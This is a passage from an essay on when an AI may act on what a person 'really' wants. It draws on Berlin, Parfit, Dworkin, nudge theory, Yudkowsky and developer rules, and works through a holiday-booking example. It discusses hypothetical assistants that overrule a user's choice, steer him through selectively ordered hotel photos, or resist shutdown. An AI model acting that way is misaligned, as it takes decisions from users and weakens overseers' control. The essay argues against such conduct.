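- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

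Beth's brainwashing would pass the first two constraints, because it removed her competing values and left her content. It need not have given her any false beliefs about the world either, so ruling it out depends mostly on bounded influence. Epistemic integrity is more useful against selective truths, such as the surgeon's boast about his hospital's results. That constraint would rule out the boast because it measures the beliefs a person ends up with instead of checking each statement.

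Bounded influence depends on the baseline, much as Armstrong and colleagues' remedy depends on the default. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor, which could allow the AI to teach the boy to love the piano. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure a change in preferences and how much to allow, and they don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones.

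An AI that avoids pushing people towards anything new can still hold them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that keep a record of each user's values and pull the user towards it. Circumstances change at a steady rate, and the user gradually adapts. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, the number of steps by which the user's values lag behind is

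Lag = (α + λ) / (λ*w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. With *w* at 0.05, a user whose assistant exerts no pull lags 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles to 40. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24.

The user may not notice this. The assistant's record trails the user's current values by 1/λ steps however strong the pull is, so a stronger pull holds the user back more without making the assistant seem to understand them any less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep using an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date.

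The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, so falling behind is always a loss. If a society were becoming more cruel, some people might be better for lagging behind. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim that people should always adapt, and note that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

They recommend assistants that adapt as their users change. But in their model, an assistant only pulls people back towards their past preferences and never tries to persuade them of anything new. If Colin's assistant persuaded him on Monday to prefer the mountains, a faster update would only make it treat that preference as his own by Tuesday.

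## Who may act on what a person really wants

Suppose Colin's assistant has avoided all these mistakes. It has correctly predicted that he would choose the mountains after a month of honest reflection, and nobody has tampered with his values. Colin hears the assistant's case for the mountains and still asks for the seaside. A correct prediction doesn't by itself entitle the assistant to book the mountains. A sister who knew him just as well would still need his permission to spend his money.

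People are sometimes right to act against what someone says he wants. They may do so with the drowsy man in the snow because he can't grasp his situation and will die if they leave him. Neither reason applies to Colin, who understands his options and risks a dull week at worst.

### Berlin's warning

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, traces how a theory about what people really want can become an excuse for forcing them. It starts with the harmless wish to be one's own master. A person may notice that his passions can rule him just as other people can, and divide himself into a "higher" self that reasons and a "lower" self that needs discipline. Then he, or someone speaking for him, identifies the higher self with something larger than one man, such as a church or a state. The state can then claim to be setting him free when it punishes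 him. The philosopher Bernard Bosanquet had already written of a "real" or "ideal" self, and the London Review of Books' *A Third Concept of Liberty* finds that Berlin echoes him almost word for word.

Berlin accepts that it can be justifiable to coerce people for their own good, towards a goal such as public health that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. A ruler who does this may truthfully say that his subjects would not resist if they understood their interests as he does. Berlin objects when the ruler adds that his subjects have therefore chosen the goal, and that he isn't coercing them. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a man would choose if he were different as what he is choosing now. A ruler who believes this can ignore every protest, because he attributes it to the protester's lower self.

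Saying "Fred wants box B" on Fred's behalf is harmless as long as he would agree once he looked inside. It is no longer harmless if he looks, still asks for box A, and someone hands him box B and tells him he chose it.

"Everything is what it is," Berlin writes, so freedom given up for the sake of justice or happiness is still freedom lost, even if the exchange was worth it. The sailors who held Captain Ahab down can say they saved his life, but not that he agreed. The distinction matters because people who admit they overruled someone have to justify it and have a reason to look for a gentler way next time, whereas they would see nothing to justify if they believed they had done what he really wanted.

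Berlin also saw that a ruler can avoid protests by changing what people wish for. If being free means being able to do as one wishes, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he offers. They might feel free, but Berlin calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom".

### The nobleman's wife

Berlin's ruler has no permission from the people he claims to speak for. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a wife whose husband, when he was much younger, gave her permission to refuse his later wishes. The husband is a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.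 He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking for her consent is only his corrupted later self.

In middle age, he asks his wife to set aside the promise she made him when he was young. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit suggests that the wife may feel she made hers to the young man, and that the older man can't release her on his behalf. Talking about earlier and later selves is a way of saying how little of the young man's character remains, and she need not believe that her husband has literally died.

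The wife can admit that her husband wants to keep his land, and that she is overruling him because he once asked her to. This avoids Berlin's impersonation, because she doesn't have to claim that deep down he still wants to give the land away.

Still, it isn't obvious why the young man's wishes should prevail. Most supporters of self-binding directives for bipolar disorder expected to lose the ability to decide, but the nobleman expects only to change his mind. He may also know more by middle age. Suppose he has learned that the peasants won't be able to pay the taxes and will lose the land to a moneylender within a year. The young man would have wanted to know this, and his wife could agree to revoke the document and look for a better way to help the peasants. But if her husband has merely come to enjoy being rich, this is the situation the promise was meant for.

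Asking what the young man would have thought of each reason deals with both of those cases. It works less well if the husband has spent twenty years reading economics and now sincerely believes that large estates are better for everyone. The young man might have called this change corruption, whatever the arguments for it. His wife has to decide whether her husband has learned something or lost his values, and she isn't a neutral judge, because the young man is the one she married.

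The promise looks less binding if the politics are reversed. Suppose a young nobleman despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything, in case he grows soft. In middle age he becomes generous and begs her to release him. Few people would want her to refuse. If the first promise seems more binding, that is probably partly because people approve of what the first young man wanted, the same bias that appeared in the experiments on the "true self". The peasants' need for land may be a good reason for the wife to keep the first promise and break the second, but it doesn't show whether the younger or the older husband is the real one.

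### Margo

The nobleman can argue with his wife. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer have taken part in such an argument. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to jump around in them at random. In art class she painted the same simple shapes day after day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

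In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo signed a document years earlier, when she was well, asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy for how they feel, such as a good meal or a game of softball. They have critical interests in whatever they believe makes their life good as a whole, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work. Margo's novels and paintings serve her experiential interests. Her document expresses a critical interest, because it concerns how she thought her life should end. Dworkin believes she still has this interest even though she no longer thinks about it.

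He also argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so he thinks her earlier decision, made when she could, still stands, and that respecting her autonomy means withholding the antibiotics. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat her, but he thinks anyone who did so would be violating her autonomy and should not claim to be respecting it, which is the same honesty Berlin asked of rulers.

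The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She points out that people who sign such documents may know little about life with dementia. A patient who refuses treatment today can talk it over with a doctor and change her mind at the last moment, but Margo can't reconsider what she signed. Many people also don't think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. Dresser would give much more weight to the patient as she is now, who enjoys her life and would lose it.

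Her point about information is strong if Margo signed because she expected to be frightened and miserable. In that case she was like Fred asking for box A, and her present happiness is the fact she lacked. But a healthy woman might foresee that she would be content painting the same shapes every day and be appalled by that, so telling her how happy she was going to be would not change her mind.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether patients like Margo have only experiential interests. She argues that people can value something without having a view of their life as a whole, as long as they think it is worth caring about and so would regard losing interest in it as a loss, not just a change of taste. Many people with Alzheimer's can still do this, at least in the earlier and middle stages. Dr B, one of her examples, dismissed the games at his day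 centre as "filler" but took pride in helping with a scientist's research. Such patients may not be able to work out how to live by their values, but other people can help them do it.

Margo's cheerfulness alone doesn't show whether she values her painting in this sense. If she would be just as happy doing anything else that passed the morning, Dworkin's description fits her. If she cares whether a picture comes out well, and would be sorry to stop caring, she has present values to weigh against those she had when she signed.

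Later approval can't settle the matter, because Margo won't remember the document well enough to object if the doctors treat her, and she will be dead if they don't. Treatment at least lets everyone learn more about what she still cares about, but if the earlier Margo dreaded these extra years, nobody can undo them. Withholding an easy cure from a happy woman seems hard to justify unless she made clear that she had imagined being happy and still wanted to refuse.

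### The rational agent inside

Economists have a version of this dispute about much smaller choices. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers take more of whatever is there. Thaler and Sunstein say she should choose the arrangement that leaves customers better off "as judged by themselves". They count a choice as mistaken if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, so they don't simply mean what customers say as they pay.

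Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). An economist who uses it looks at people's actual choices, identifies the effects of error, and tries to work out what people would have chosen without those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. They find no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

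Suppose Joe is choosing between cake and fruit, and takes whichever is at the front. He knows what both will do to his health and doesn't regret either choice. Even if the position of the food shouldn't matter, removing its influence doesn't reveal which one he really wants. More information won't help, because he already has it. Better reasoning won't help either, because he can't work out by reasoning how much he feels like eating cake. He may simply want cake when he sees it first. Savage's reasoning about the lottery tickets also began from a gut reaction.

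Sunstein has replied that many nudges don't need an inner agent. A satellite navigation system helps drivers reach a place they have already chosen, so it is easy to say they are better off by their own standards. Someone who asks for help giving up cake has also set the standard. This is a good answer for people like Fred, but it doesn't help with Joe, who has no settled view for the manager to serve. She may still put the fruit first because it is healthier, but she should give that as her reason and not say that Joe wanted fruit all along.

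Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they want, even if they want different things on different days. That avoids guessing what an idealized Joe would eat, but something still has to go at the front of the counter. Similarly, an assistant listing hotels for Colin has to show one of them first, though it can let him sort the list himself.

### Friends and genies

A manager who puts fruit at the front leaves the cake within reach, but Yudkowsky considers helpers who might go further, and he sets a strict limit for human ones. He says that in everyday life, people shouldn't act on a friend's extrapolated volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".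 People shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, and calls these exceptions dangerous.

This limit doesn't depend on Fred being right. He may have misunderstood the argument, or be too proud to give in. Yudkowsky's reasons are that the helper's predictions may be wrong and the helper's motives may be mixed. The limit would make sense even if friends were right slightly more often than Fred, because a friend who is allowed to overrule him will also do so when the friend is wrong.

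The right choice is less clear when Fred refuses to listen. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky counts this as muddle, because Fred's wishes contradict each other. A friend could reasonably give Fred box A and put box B somewhere safe.

Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions. He compares it to a genie given to Fred, who comes from a remote island and has no idea what it can do. The genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, but Fred tells it to stop answering back and follow orders, so it grants the wish and he dies. Yudkowsky doesn't think whoever gave Fred the genie was helping him, and he sees little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and with a bullet. Human friends can usually obey Fred safely because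 neither he nor they can do very much, but the genie is so powerful that granting one ignorant wish can be catastrophic.

But the genie's power is also a reason to worry about its judgement. If it misreads Fred, it could ruin his life and remain certain that he would have approved, whereas a friend who misreads him may spoil his holiday. The example shows that a powerful system should sometimes refuse an order, but not that it should then do what it thinks Fred ought to have ordered.

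Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in his plan for an AI that would act on the combined extrapolated volition of humanity. As in his cheesecake example, predicted regret would be a stronger reason to stop an act than to require one. His AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If humanity's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, a young AI of this kind should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

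Preventing one thing usually leaves people more freedom than requiring one thing, but enough prohibitions can amount to a command. If Colin is considering ten resorts and his assistant refuses to book one because the hotel has closed, he still has nine. If it refuses nine because it predicts he would regret them, it has chosen his holiday. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he would require more agreement as the AI rules out a larger share of possible futures.

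Predicted regret also misses changes like Beth's, so an AI that watched only for regret would have let her dean go ahead.

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had decided that these rules were optional features of a pleasant future and not necessarily part of the AI's starting design. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every large change would make it too hard for people to replace whatever the programmers had got wrong. He still thought that such a future should have a small set of understandable background rules, and that humanity's extrapolated volition should not "optimize every detail of individual lives", a limit that would rule out choosing Colin's holiday for him.

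### Colin says no

Today's assistants can misjudge people as the friend can, and some can also act as the genie does, by sending messages and spending money. Developers have begun to publish rules for how their assistants should behave when a user disagrees with them.

Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview", including ones Claude would not make. Claude may express concerns but should then generally help in the way the user wants. It should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their "rational agency", and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic regards it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

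The constitution also refers to what users would endorse on reflection, mainly when it discusses how far people should depend on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it and can keep asking Claude for it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may need a different kind of help. In this passage, reflective endorsement limits what Claude may encourage, but it doesn't permit Claude to overrule a user's decision.

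OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, takes a similar position. An assistant must never steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively. It may push back politely when a request works against the user's interests, which OpenAI judges by the user's own long-term goals, but it should respect the user's final decision. An assistant that carries out tasks should also stay within limits the user has agreed to.

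Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, addresses autonomy through human control over AI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code would bar the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) as a constitution of sorts for future models. Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

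Suppose Colin's assistant tells him that rain is likely at the coast, that the hotel gives no refunds, and that he complained of boredom there last summer. He replies that he has read this and still wants the seaside. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, the assistant should book the seaside. It has given its reasons, the decision is his, and booking the mountains would go beyond what he asked. A ban on resisting shutdown also protects him, because he could stop a mistaken booking halfway through. But an assistant could obey that ban and still talk him into choosing the mountains before it books anything.

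The rules about manipulation matter more if the assistant accepts Colin's decision and then tries to undo it. It might list the seaside hotels with the gloomiest photographs first to get him to reconsider. Every photograph is genuine, but OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis covers this. Anthropic's warning sign does too, since the assistant would hardly want to tell Colin why it chose that order. If it put the cheapest hotel first because he had asked it to save money, it could readily tell him so.

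Long-term goals and reflective endorsement are harder to use as guides because the assistant has to predict them. An assistant could keep pushing Colin and justify it by claiming that his long-term goal is adventure, much as Williams and colleagues' therapist model justified its harmful advice. If the assistant uses such predictions only to decide what to mention, and leaves the booking to Colin, a wrong prediction wastes only a few minutes of his reading time.

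Suppose that in January, after another wet week at the coast, Colin told the assistant not to let him book the seaside again. In May he asks it to book the seaside. The assistant is in a position like that of the nobleman's wife, though with much less at stake. It should remind him of what he said, since he may have forgotten, and ask whether he still wants to go ahead. If he does, it should book the trip, because he understands the choice and never said in January what should happen if he changed his mind. If he had asked for a day's delay before any seaside booking, the assistant could hold him to that, because he chose the delay himself and can still go.
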